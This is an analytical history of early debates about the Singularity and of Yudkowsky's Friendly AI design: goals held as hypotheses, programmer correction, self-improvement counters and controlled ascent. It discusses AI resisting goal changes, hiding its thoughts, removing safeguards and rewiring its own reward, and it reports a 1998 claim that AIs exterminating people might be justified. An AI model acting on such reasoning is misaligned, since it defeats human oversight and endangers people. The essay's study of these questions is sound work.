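His longer essay describes one mistake of this kind. Designers want a superintelligence to solve a hard physics problem, so they make it feel pleasure when it succeeds. But it understands its own machinery and can rewire it, so it switches the pleasure on directly and loses interest in the problem. Bostrom's remedy was to make the solution itself the goal, since the machine couldn't achieve that by changing how it feels.

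If the track hypothesis is roughly right, people can affect the later world without knowing what it will look like. They only need to know that the first superintelligence's values will determine where the world goes, and to have some influence over those values.

### "Unknowable" as a mental block

Hanson's more practical complaint was that the word "unknowable" kept a great many intelligent people from thinking seriously about anything past a certain point. Many of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Hanson also repeated Sandberg's comparison with the will of God. Sandberg himself worried that people who saw the Singularity as destiny would feel helpless before it. Nielsen used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for the related view that new technology will make possible everything physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict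 anything.

These complaints are about what a belief does to people, so they don't settle whether it is true. But they weaken the evidence for it, because if people drop a question as soon as it comes up, their lack of answers is no sign that there aren't any. Bostrom similarly wrote in his essay that the claim that we can know nothing about superintelligence is itself a philosophical thesis, which someone would have to argue for.

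Even Vinge liked to play with scenarios, he told the commentators, because they could suggest symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies. In one, the Singularity never happens, because large software systems keep failing however fast the hardware becomes. He suggested checking for this by watching how programmers build very large systems. He would bet on the failures if they kept to deterministic engineering, but if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was probably coming.

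He also imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever got there first would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours they take very big risks. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event". Someone who finds the story plausible has a reason to try to prevent such a race even if she doesn't know what superhuman minds would be like, because she can understand human extinction.

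### Yudkowsky's case for going ahead anyway

In his comment for the symposium, by contrast, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't model the Singularity but still urged people towards it. He described the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts as a target date, not a prediction.

He began by admitting he couldn't work out the ultimate good. He thought minds more intelligent than his would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about, so it was sensible to create them and leave the question to them. He argued that if the Singularity was evil, they would discover that too, since they could think of any rational objection a human could, and would then change course or shut themselves down. He accepted that the new minds might exterminate people, but wrote that their reasons would be so compelling that any victim would agree with them if he were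 as intelligent as they were. He also warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, and that he would choose it over humanity if he had to.

This approach relies on several predictions about superhuman minds, even though it seems to offer a way to act well in complete ignorance. It works only if moral questions have true answers and the new minds find those answers and act on them. Yudkowsky openly made the first assumption. He conceded that if morality was instead arbitrary and a product of evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

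Bostrom, writing for the same symposium, denied that intelligence brings good motives. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and pursue some worthy goal, since this is at most a law of human psychology and may not even be that. In his view, a superintelligence that existed to make park benches could understand ethics better than any human and still keep making benches. If so, creating greater intelligence does not by itself improve the outcome. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about this.

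Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and said that this should make him careful about its conclusions. He noted that Yudkowsky had claimed both that the Singularity is good and that it is nearly inevitable. Many of the most successful ideologies combine claims like these, he said, whether or not the claims are true, and sometimes they are.

The combination is also an odd basis for activism, since there seems little point in working for something that will happen anyway. Yudkowsky answered that people could still affect how and when it happened. He expected that a slow approach could last a generation, with societies breaking down and the threat of a nanotechnological war that would make nuclear annihilation "look sane". He thought an AI that improved itself quickly would spare humanity that period. So even in 1998 he had a view about which route was safer, which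 meant he thought he could predict something about each.

### Kurzweil and the role of effort

By 2002 Yudkowsky was criticising Kurzweil for leaving no room for efforts to shape the Singularity. Goertzel had written on SL4 that Kurzweil was helping people to understand the Singularity and surely wanted to nudge it in a better direction. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 15 June that Kurzweil wanted to predict the Singularity and had no interest in nudging it. He wrote that whenever they had spoken, Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

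Yudkowsky's explanation was that Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the Singularity would happen, and that any role for individuals made his case look weaker. If some action would improve the chances of a good Singularity, then without it the Singularity might go badly or not happen at all. A speaker who wants his forecast to sound certain is therefore tempted to deny that the action matters.

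Yudkowsky also reported two remarks by Kurzweil that he found bizarre. In a chat with Vinge, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but said that the Singularity would not begin to tear "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. At a Foresight gathering, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technological development. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to continue. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean the ordinary progress of technology, which would one day produce superhuman minds and then continue at the same pace.

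Yudkowsky's account is one side of an argument and rests largely on conversations. He thought Kurzweil was misusing the name of Yudkowsky's own cause. Goertzel read Kurzweil's motives the opposite way. Kurzweil's later actions fit Goertzel's reading better, since he helped found the Singularity Summit and became a director of the Singularity Institute, which existed to influence the outcome. Kurzweil may have changed his mind by then, or Yudkowsky may have mistaken a debating tactic for a conviction.

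If Kurzweil did hold the view that Yudkowsky described, he thought the future was so clear that there was nothing left to decide. Believers in strong unknowability reach the same practical conclusion from the opposite belief, that nobody can see where the world is going.

### What a planner needs to know

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the probability of a good outcome is 0.5. If nobody can shift that probability, effort is worth nothing. The same would be true if the probability were 0.9 and everybody knew it.

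Now suppose that a certain effort has a 60 percent chance of adding 0.1 to the probability of a good outcome, and a 40 percent chance of subtracting 0.1 from it. The expected gain is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02.

On average, the effort raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.52, and it is worth making if that gain is worth more than the resources it uses. The starting probability does not affect this decision, because the gain would still be 0.02 if that probability were 0.3 or 0.7. So a planner does not need an accurate forecast of the outcome, but she needs some idea of whether her effort pushes in the right direction.

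The critics' strongest argument is therefore that the planner's effort might do harm. If a critic persuades her that it is as likely to hurt as to help, the expected gain falls to zero, and he doesn't have to prove that the outcome is unknowable. If he persuades her that it has only a 40 percent chance of helping, she should stop. The size of the possible harm matters too. If the effort might subtract 0.2 instead of 0.1, then even with a 60 percent chance of helping, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.02.

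The participants in 1998 disagreed about direction in this way. If the track hypothesis is right, designers have a strong reason to build good values into the first superintelligence. But Yudkowsky argued at the time that imposing goals on an AI was a "hideously bad idea". He wrote that if programmers tell an AI to serve humans, the meanings of the words may change until "serve" can mean exterminate, and the AI will keep following the instruction. He wanted the AI to hold only goals that it could support by logic, so that if its reasoning went wrong, the goals would collapse and leave it inert. A designer who took both arguments seriously would agree that the first AI's values matter a great deal, but would not know whether to give it any.

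The same arithmetic gives Hanson and Sandberg a better argument than the one about mental blocks. If the planner could find out beforehand whether her effort would help, she would go ahead only if it would, and her expected gain would be 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, three times as much as before. So inquiry can be worth more than the effort, provided there is something to find out.

### Preparing without an accurate forecast

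People who studied other technologies had met the same problem. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who worked on science policy at Columbia University, presented the paper *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation* at an American government workshop in September 2000. They considered it impossible to predict the future of nanotechnology and its impacts, but argued that preparation "does not require accurate prediction". They thought it required a foundation of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that could adapt in time.

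Crow and Sarewitz wanted researchers to study how societies had responded to earlier technologies, and to keep a database of nanotechnology research, patents and products as they appeared. They also wanted scientists, policy makers and members of the public to assess the technology together while it was still developing.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, cited them as an example of the "extreme view" that people can or should do away with prediction altogether. He answered that everything on their list relies on prediction in some way. Experience is useful only if its lessons will apply to future situations. Close attention to the present is futile unless it helps people predict what will happen next. And nobody can tell which institutions will prove resilient without some idea of what they will have to withstand. Bostrom recommended flexible plans as well, but he thought people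 should also try to make better predictions, especially about what would follow from a particular action.

Bostrom added that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours.

He was right that preparation depends on prediction, but he exaggerated the disagreement. Crow and Sarewitz had denied only that the predictions need to be accurate, and they made some modest ones themselves. For example, they expected that better medical sensors would reveal more about each person's future health and that insurers would want to use this information when deciding whom to cover. They thought this might undermine the sharing of risk that insurance depends on.

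Their advice suits a soft takeoff much better than a hard one, in which institutions might have only hours to adapt. Bostrom warned of traps that people can avoid only if they foresee them, and a hard takeoff could easily be one.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers have since debated a more general form of the problem. In 2000 James Lenman argued that consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, fails because nobody can predict the long-term consequences of any act.

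Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gave the example of helping an old lady across the road on the way home. This delays both people slightly, and they then delay or hurry others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is very likely to change which child it is. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help.

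Greaves thought such effects wouldn't fade with time, because each new person goes on to affect others. We also can't rely on the good and bad effects to cancel out. If many independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the expected distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many effects would make that distance about ten times as large.

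Greaves accepted that nobody can know which of two acts will turn out better, but she argued that it is still possible to choose between them. There is no more reason to expect distant good from helping the old lady and distant harm from walking past than to expect the reverse. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. The equivalent in the invented example is an effort with a 50 percent chance of helping and a 50 percent chance of doing equal harm.

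Her reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman rejected the principle, and it does lead to contradictions if applied carelessly. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is one of ten colours. The probability that it is red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one in ten, because there are ten colours it could be. Greaves thought such puzzles weakened the principle much less than Lenman supposed. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends it differently, arguing that it cannot be justified independently but that all practical reasoning needs it, so people who gave it up would lose far more than consequentialism.

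Greaves called cases like the old lady's "simple". She thought there were also "complex" cases, in which nobody would claim that the principle applies, and that cluelessness about these was a real problem. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later reply, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believed.

Preparing for the Singularity seems to be one of the hard cases. A designer deciding whether to give an AI goals can't assume that the possible benefit and the possible harm are equal and cancel out, because she has a different argument for each. One is that good values would settle the outcome for the better, and the other is that goals she imposed might turn into something monstrous. To weigh these arguments, she has to look at how such a machine would work.

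## How was Friendly AI meant to cope with its designers' ignorance?

In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted an AI that held only goals it could support by logic, but by June 2001 he had changed his mind. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the programmers give the AI goals from the start, but the AI treats those goals as guesses that may be wrong. Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, so he put most of his effort into designing an AI that could find their mistakes and would want to correct them.

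He split the work into three problems. *Content* is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly. *Acquisition* is building an AI that can learn what is Friendly, and *structure* is building one that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because anyone who builds an intelligent machine has to teach it skills and facts. If the AI had good structure and could learn well, wrong content would be a small risk, since it could correct the mistakes later.

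The AI still needed some initial content, and Yudkowsky's stopgap was "volition-based Friendliness". Under this, the AI was to avoid causing anyone unwanted pain, death or change, try to do something about these when it saw them, and try to fulfil people's requests.

### Assume the harder case

Yudkowsky explained his attitude to uncertainty with a toll bridge. A cautious planner estimating its revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, but one deciding how strong to build it assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Forecasters who want to sound cautious about AI predict slow, modest change, as if they were estimating revenue. Yudkowsky thought that designers should instead prepare for much faster and larger change than they expect, as they would when deciding how strong to build the bridge.

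| Question | The easier assumption | The assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the AI take to surpass people? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| How much does its mind change on the way? | A little | Drastically |
| Does it need human cooperation? | Yes, it has to work within the economy | No, it has advanced nanotechnology of its own |
| Can people correct a disaster? | Yes, someone can pull the plug | No, so the first version must contain no fatal error |
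| Do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | No, they make fundamental philosophical errors |

Yudkowsky supported the rule with arithmetic. An AI that runs a city's traffic could affect the lives of a few million people, while a superhuman AI could affect billions. A 0.1 percent chance of the superhuman AI should therefore count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. He didn't follow such calculations strictly, but he thought they showed that designers should consider the stakes in each case as well as its likelihood.

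Under this rule, a designer has to do more when she is uncertain. If nobody knows whether an AI will take ten years or an afternoon to surpass people, she designs for the afternoon. If it takes ten years, she has wasted some work, but her design still works, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan. Yudkowsky considered a very fast takeoff the most likely case, but the rule doesn't depend on that forecast.

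He saw that a designer could take this too far and make the problem impossible. For example, he wasn't sure that any training could survive the takeoff of a system that started out very stupid. The rule is also hard to apply because an AI designer may not know which case is harder, whereas a bridge engineer always knows that heavier traffic is harder to carry. Yudkowsky listed an AI that fully understands its own goals, and can rewrite them at will, as a harder case than a neural network that can't see its own workings. That is true if the danger is that the AI will throw its goals away. But most of his safeguards work by giving the AI reasons it can examine, and those would be harder to put into a network that nobody, including the AI, can read.

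### Why prohibitions would not last

Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to constrain an AI that rewrites its own code with unbreakable rules like those governing Isaac Asimov's robots, though such rules are most people's first idea for a safe AI. An AI of this kind reviews each part of itself and keeps the parts that serve its goals. It can treat a prohibition only as evidence of what the programmer who wrote it wanted. For example, he argued that a programmer who writes a craving for ice cream into the code will succeed in the long run only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would have worked too.

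If someone deletes a fast sorting algorithm from an AI, the AI will sooner or later invent it again, because it is useful for almost anything the AI wants to do. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that lost its safeguards to restore them in the same way. He wrote, "If the AI doesn't want to be Friendly, you've already lost."

He worked this out in detail for one safeguard, that the AI should never hide its thoughts from the programmers. The programmers look at what the AI is thinking, compare it with their own better understanding of Friendliness, and make corrections. An AI that understands this process and wants to be Friendly can see that hiding its thoughts would disrupt the process. It can also imagine a future version of itself that has decided to hide something. That version might have a good reason, but it is more likely to have gone wrong. So the AI has a reason to help the programmers build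 a record of its thoughts that no later version can alter.

### Goals as hypotheses

Suppose an AI is certain of its three supergoals, and a programmer wants to delete the third. The AI predicts that its later self will pursue only two goals if it allows the change, but all three if it blocks it. The second outcome is better by its present standards, so the AI resists, and making it more intelligent only makes it better at resisting.

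Yudkowsky noticed that subgoals don't cause this trouble. If an AI does something only because it expects a certain result, and then learns that the result won't follow, it has no reason to continue. He wanted supergoals to be open to correction in the same way, and called his method *external reference semantics*. The AI uses the word "Friendliness" to refer to something outside its own mind, and treats its description of Friendliness as a theory. People think about the sky in the same way, since they understand that becoming convinced it is green wouldn't change its color.

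Yudkowsky's AI tries to achieve the thing that its list of aims approximately describes. It therefore has no reason to replace the contents of the list with something easy, which would count as success for an AI trying to achieve "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains." It also has no reason to defend the list against its programmers, as an AI would if the fixed list itself were its goal.

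The AI then treats what the programmers type as evidence about Friendliness. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 90 percent confident that an action, X, is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and considers what the programmer would say in each.

| The programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | The AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% likely to be Friendly |
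| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 99.90% likely to be unFriendly |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% likely to be Friendly |

One sentence from the programmer nearly settles the question, even if it contradicts the AI's earlier belief. The AI treats silence as slight approval, because these programmers are more likely to speak up when something is wrong.

The AI also has a reason to keep asking what Friendliness is. If an action has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the action has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description makes no difference to most choices, because it applies equally to all the options. But it counts against any action that would stop the AI from learning more, such as locking the programmers out.

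All of this depends on the AI really treating the programmers' words as evidence about something else. Yudkowsky warned that attaching a number to each goal and calling it a probability is not enough, because the AI may pursue whatever events raise the numbers. In one of his dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer tries again with an AI whose real goal is his satisfaction with its goals, and that AI offers to rewire his brain to make him completely satisfied.

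The AI's trust in the programmers is also circular, as Yudkowsky admitted, because it rests on their having typed in that they are trustworthy. He thought this harmless if the statement is true, and the AI can partly check it. If the programmers claim 99 percent confidence in each of a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be right, the AI will start to treat their "99 percent" as 95 percent. But if it finds independent grounds for a 0.2 percent chance that human bias has corrupted everything they say, nothing they type will raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8 percent.

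### Where the programmers get their answers

Sooner or later the AI will ask how the programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each of several thousand vehicles to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Before they reach vehicle 4,145, a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers. The AI will probably guess 40 for that vehicle too, because a single general rule in the programmers' heads explains the instructions far better than thousands of separate coincidences. By inferring that rule, the AI begins to learn the reason behind the orders.

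Yudkowsky called such reasons *shapers*. A shaper is anything that produces moral conclusions or changes other shapers. The belief that all people are morally equal is one, and the deeper habit of demanding a reason before treating anyone differently is another. People also use some shapers to reject others, as when someone distrusts an opinion because she knows it comes from fear. An AI that learns the programmers' shapers along with their answers can predict what they would say about new cases and notice when one of their answers doesn't follow from their reasons.

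People often can't give all their reasons, so Yudkowsky proposed *anchors*, statements like "this seems wrong, but I'm not sure I know why." If the reason the programmer did give turns out to be mistaken, the AI keeps the conclusion and looks for the missing reason, by asking her questions or using what it knows about people. He warned programmers not to anchor everything out of nervousness. The AI would correctly conclude that they were nervous, and if it thought the nervousness unjustified, it would discount all the anchors.

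Yudkowsky also wanted the result not to depend on who the programmers were. The AI was to trace their morality back to what nearly all humans share and leave out their personal opinions. He argued that if you overlay the wishes of everyone on Earth, selfishness mostly cancels out, because each person favours someone different, while altruism adds up, like the light in a laser beam. This is plausible for selfishness, but loyalties to a religion or nation can be shared by hundreds of millions of people and would not cancel out. Yudkowsky would presumably have counted such loyalties as personal opinions. The result therefore depends heavily on how the AI separates what nearly all humans share from opinions they have picked up.

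### Mistakes in the design itself

An AI can correct its goals in these ways only if its designers thought to give it the means. They may have left out something important, so Yudkowsky added *causal validity semantics*, which lets the AI treat its own design as possibly mistaken.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see itself as the result of a plan that began in its programmers' minds. He compared errors in carrying out that plan to typing errors. Someone who means to type "friendly" but sees "frqendly" corrects it and carries on, unless she has some reason to prefer the misspelling. Similarly, the AI would correct for a bug, a burst of radiation that changes a bit of memory, or a design that doesn't do what the programmers hoped. In each case it would work out what it would have been like without the interference and change itself accordingly. If the programmers decided that causal validity semantics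 was itself a mistake, the AI should ideally help them replace it.

Yudkowsky thought this would also protect the AI in what he called a philosophical crisis, when it discovers a human error so basic that it seems to invalidate everything its programmers taught it. He relied on a rule he found deep in human thinking, that an effect can't be more valid than its causes. If the AI concludes that its makers were so wrong that it should follow a purpose of its own, it has to consider where that purpose came from. If it also came from the makers, the same doubt applies to it, and if it came from a random fault, there was never any reason to trust it.

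But under this rule nothing could be valid, because every chain of causes eventually leads back to chemicals, which aren't valid or invalid. Yudkowsky answered that a rule that eliminates everything also eliminates any reason to apply it. He thought the AI should instead use all its principles together to judge each one, as human philosophers do. He was "still slightly shaky on this part", and Goertzel came to doubt that a mind could keep its goals stable while revising itself so much.

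### A wrong instruction, step by step

Yudkowsky illustrated how people argue about morality with the deliberately silly proposal that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count for half, because those people are responsible for 90 percent of all mime performances. A programmer might sincerely believe this and give it to a young AI as an instruction.

The AI has seen thousands of decisions in which surnames didn't matter, so it starts by giving the rule a low probability of being Friendly, say 10 percent. In Yudkowsky's table, the programmer endorses 80 percent of Friendly actions and 1 percent of unFriendly ones. Out of 1,000 rules as doubtful as this one, she would endorse 80 of the 100 that are Friendly and 9 of the 900 that are unFriendly. Her endorsement therefore raises the probability that the rule is Friendly to 80 in 89, or about 90 percent.

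A well-trained AI would check before acting on a rule this odd. In the last of the dialogues about mommy and daddy, the AI pauses for a few seconds and asks whether it has understood, since a short delay does much less harm than accidentally destroying the Midwest. The programmer with the mime theory confirms what she said. The AI asks why, and records that her answer rests on her claim about mimes and on the principle that nobody deserves special treatment without a reason.

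Later the AI finds theatre records showing that names beginning with P are no more common among mimes than among other people. It now knows that the false figure would have led the programmer to endorse the rule whether or not the rule was Friendly. Her endorsement is therefore no longer evidence, and the probability returns to 10 percent. The AI keeps her principle, replaces the false figure with the true one, and concludes that people whose names begin with P should count as much as anyone else.

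If she had marked the rule as an anchor, the AI would first look for a reason she hadn't mentioned. It might find a grudge against a former employer called Parker, which she would be embarrassed to rely on. It would then tell her what it had found. If she agreed that the rule was unFriendly, the probability that it was Friendly after all would fall to about 1 in 81,000.

If instead the designers had never given the AI a way to represent reasons, the theatre records would change nothing, because the rule would be just one more statement from a reliable source. The AI would need causal validity semantics to recognise that its makers would have wanted it to understand reasons, and that somebody should change the design.

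A deliberate lie would be much worse than a mistake. The AI could infer little about a programmer's other beliefs from one wrong belief about mimes. But if she lied to it, she may also have lied about how to detect lies and whether she could be trusted. Yudkowsky thought that a lie about something basic could invalidate nearly everything the AI had learned, so he told programmers never to lie to it or even exaggerate their certainty.

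The AI may also be the one that is wrong, so Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to complain as much as possible and then follow the humans' decision. A programmer who clung to her theory after seeing the theatre records could therefore keep the AI treating people unfairly for some time. Yudkowsky defended this choice in an SL4 post of 23 June 2002, *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, through an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer explains that going along with mistaken humans is probably a recoverable error, while overriding humans who are right is not. Aileen can't use this advice at first, because an AI with a basic flaw in its reasoning would still conclude that it was right. The programmer replies that if the humans are wrong, Aileen will probably still be able to see it later. Aileen accepts this and works out an exception. If the programmers start to contradict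 what they once taught it about recognising mistakes, just to make it agree, they are more likely to be the ones in error.

### Safeguards while the AI grows

*Creating Friendly AI* provided the background to the Institute's recommendations to developers, the *Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky recommended that companies that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI build each structural feature one stage before the AI needed it. For example, an AI needs external reference semantics once it can resist changes to its goals, and causal validity semantics once it can imagine that its makers were fundamentally wrong. Companies could settle for the 10 percent of the work on moral content that gave 90 percent of the benefit. The Institute, however, wanted its own AI to have as much Friendliness as a mind of that intelligence could use.

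The most practical safeguard was a counter that tracked the AI's improvements to itself. If an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements in a day, and 50,000 have built up since a programmer last checked it, it should stop improving and call the programmers. If it still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 separate code should force it to shut down. Yudkowsky thought that every self-improving program, however primitive, should have such a counter. He pointed out that when Lenat first ran Eurisko, it had nothing to guide it if a takeoff had begun. But the counter measures only the number of improvements, so it would miss an AI that made a few very large ones.

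A more mature AI would notice the counter and might remove it, so it would need to agree with the counter's purpose. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to believe that improving itself leads to Friendliness only while its programmers keep up. If it got too far ahead of them, it would expect further improvement to make a bad outcome more likely, and so would have its own reason to wait. He called this a *controlled ascent* and said he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one.

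Other safeguards were for testing and inspecting the AI. In a "wisdom tournament", the AI would work out how it would have behaved with false information, faulty hardware or even an urge to kill, and learn from the cases in which it would have failed. A "flight recorder" would store every input, so that programmers could reconstruct any past state of the AI and look for the moment when it decided to deceive them. Yudkowsky expected that only very rich projects could afford one, so he suggested a cheaper substitute, in which the AI would help to build a system that continually wrote out the AI's thoughts in readable form.

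Eventually the AI would understand its programmers so well that it could predict everything they might tell it, and their words would give it no new information. It would then have to do what they would have told it to do for good reasons. If there was still a flaw that neither it nor they could recognise, nobody outside could correct it.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the part of the theory that describes what a Friendly AI should aim at. Yudkowsky first called the proposal Collective Volition. In May he wrote that the text shouldn't become badly obsolete until late June, but he then added a note that an unexpected insight had come in two days.

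Under the 2004 proposal, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it acts on the wishes they would then share. This relieves programmers of questions like one that worried Yudkowsky in 2001. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, nobody may interfere with a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad can suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to ask for help. Yudkowsky wondered whether the citizen could have authorised help in advance. A programmer who gives the AI volition-based Friendliness needs at least a provisional answer to such questions, whereas under the later proposal she can leave the AI to answer them by working out what people would want.

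By late 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) was insisting that the programmers must not give the AI their own values at all. The AI should instead take the values that people would settle on after full reflection, overlay these values across the whole species, and write new code to replace itself, choosing the code with the most coherent support. He hoped for a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, but he considered himself barred from programming that outcome in.

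The 2001 design already used the idea of overlaying everyone's wishes to define the morality that the AI would eventually reach. Now working out that overlay became the AI's central task. The programmers no longer have to know whether a mad citizen should get help, but they must still know how to calculate what people would want. They have to decide what "knowing more" means, and what the AI should do if people would still disagree after learning everything relevant. If people's final values would depend on what they learned first, the programmers have to choose an order or a way of selecting one.

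In a comment on the 2008 post, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky still wanted to give the AI something he loved, even if it was a procedure. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie fairly isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes it all, even though both are doing what they want. This is a good defence of his motives, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point that the designers would still be choosing for everyone. Hibbard's objection to leaving such choices to private designers applies to the procedure as much as to a list of values.

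### What the designers still had to know

None of this could work until somebody knew how to build a general intelligence. The diagrams in *Creating Friendly AI* show goals as boxes connected by arrows. Yudkowsky warned that they resembled the AI's thoughts about as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. A box labelled "Fulfill user requests" stands for a complicated mass of concepts and memories that the programmers would have to create.

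The programmers also needed enough ethics to start the AI off in the right direction. It had to begin with the beliefs that altruism is good and that inventing excuses is bad. Yudkowsky wrote that it shouldn't matter where these beliefs came from, as long as the AI had them. The programmers also had to know roughly how far the AI had developed, so that they could add each feature in time.

Some of the design was ready to use. An ordinary programmer could have written the counter. Yudkowsky also thought that external reference semantics was fairly simple, and that people could add it to any existing AI that stored its goals explicitly. But he had warned that a program could attach probabilities to its goals and still give only "the temporary illusion of flexibility". He described how real flexibility would differ mostly in terms of how the AI would think and behave, and gave no code that would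 produce it.

The later parts were vaguer still. *Creating Friendly AI* doesn't list the shapers that all humans share. When a reader asked for evidence about them in 2002, Yudkowsky answered in *Re: QUES: CFAI +* that he had argued only that *some* set exists, and that the AI would have to find it. He also hadn't found a safe way to run a wisdom tournament, because simulating a hostile AI accurately enough to learn from it more or less creates one. His best idea, an imaginary "shadowself" inside the AI's own mind, was a rough sketch.

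The most serious gap was in Yudkowsky's timetable. He wrote that an AI would need high intelligence to reason usefully about shapers, and that what it knew of them might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible. When a takeoff can begin depends on the available computing power and on how well the AI rewrites its own code, not on how much it has learned about morality. So in the case he told designers to plan for, the AI might start to take off before the main method for correcting its morality worked. He was counting on the controlled ascent to give the programmers time to catch up.

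### Yudkowsky's later view

In 2001 Yudkowsky called his final conclusions about causal validity very tentative and expected they might need correcting. A year later he was more confident, though still tentative, and wrote in *Re: QUES: CFAI +* that the design seemed to him "structurally inescapable", because the AI should be able to recognise any failure he could imagine. He had written the document so that someone could continue the work if a truck ran him over, and in his view the correct conclusion for a reader was "I now know how to build a Friendly AI."

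Yudkowsky's 2001 design relied on an AI that would tolerate and repair errors. He claimed that it could recover from any error, however horrifying, if its causal validity semantics was complete. By 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive changes the AI made to itself, and he wrote that a single misstep could be fatal. Without such a guarantee, he expected the AI's values to drift while it improved itself haphazardly, then freeze forever once it knew how to preserve them. One reader complained that there had been no visible progress since 2004.

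Five years later, Yudkowsky was still setting out the basic problems. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says his next task is to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI" as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

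## Can designers foresee what a mind smarter than themselves will do?

Goertzel thought that Friendliness was the wrong highest value to give a mind that would keep rewriting itself. He was building his own AI, Novamente, and had been arguing with Yudkowsky about the question since 2000, on SL4 and in person. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) asked which moral systems were likely to survive among AIs. If designers chose one that was unlikely to survive, he expected the AI to lose it, however carefully they had installed it.

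### Abstract values at the top

Goertzel distinguished basic values, which are general, from the derived values that people build on them. Nearly every culture values human life, he wrote, but cultures derive very different rules from it. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, for example, while people in many other countries considered it barbaric. If humans disagree this much despite having the same biology, nobody should expect a machine built on different principles to arrive at human rules by itself. An AI that valued life in general might treat the value of human life as a special case, much as people treat the value of cows.

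He also theorised that the mind is a "dual network", in which concepts form both a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones higher up, and a web of other connections. The part of the mind that handles an abstract concept has a good deal of control over the parts that handle the concepts below it, so the part that handles "animal" would partly direct the part that handles "dog". Values follow the same pattern, with the basic ones near the top.

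By this standard Yudkowsky's design was upside down, because it put a fairly concrete value, being good to humans, at the top and derived more general ones, such as creating new ideas, from it. Goertzel believed that complex systems tend to settle into the dual-network form, so an AI that kept modifying itself would eventually rearrange its values to fit. In his view, designers who first gave it the wrong form were "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" later.

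Goertzel admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis. He thought self-modification was extremely likely to destroy an AI's Friendliness, while Yudkowsky seemed to think it was unlikely. Goertzel said nobody had the science or mathematics to work out who was right.

His examples don't clearly support the idea that abstract values last longer. He suggested that "value and protect children" may be a basic human value, but it is quite concrete. If it is a basic value, it has lasted because evolution gave it to every generation of mammals, and its level of abstraction mattered little. A machine's concrete values might also last if something kept restoring them.

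### Wiring and teaching

Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the signals that produce pleasure in a human brain. Programmers could wire it to respond whenever the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old ones that had been useful. A program can measure all of these mathematically, so Goertzel called the corresponding values Easy. Valuing life or the happiness of others was Hard, because a young AI has no concept of life or happiness that programmers could connect to the node. Humans can have compassion as a basic value because they are born with a lot of machinery for things like recognising faces.

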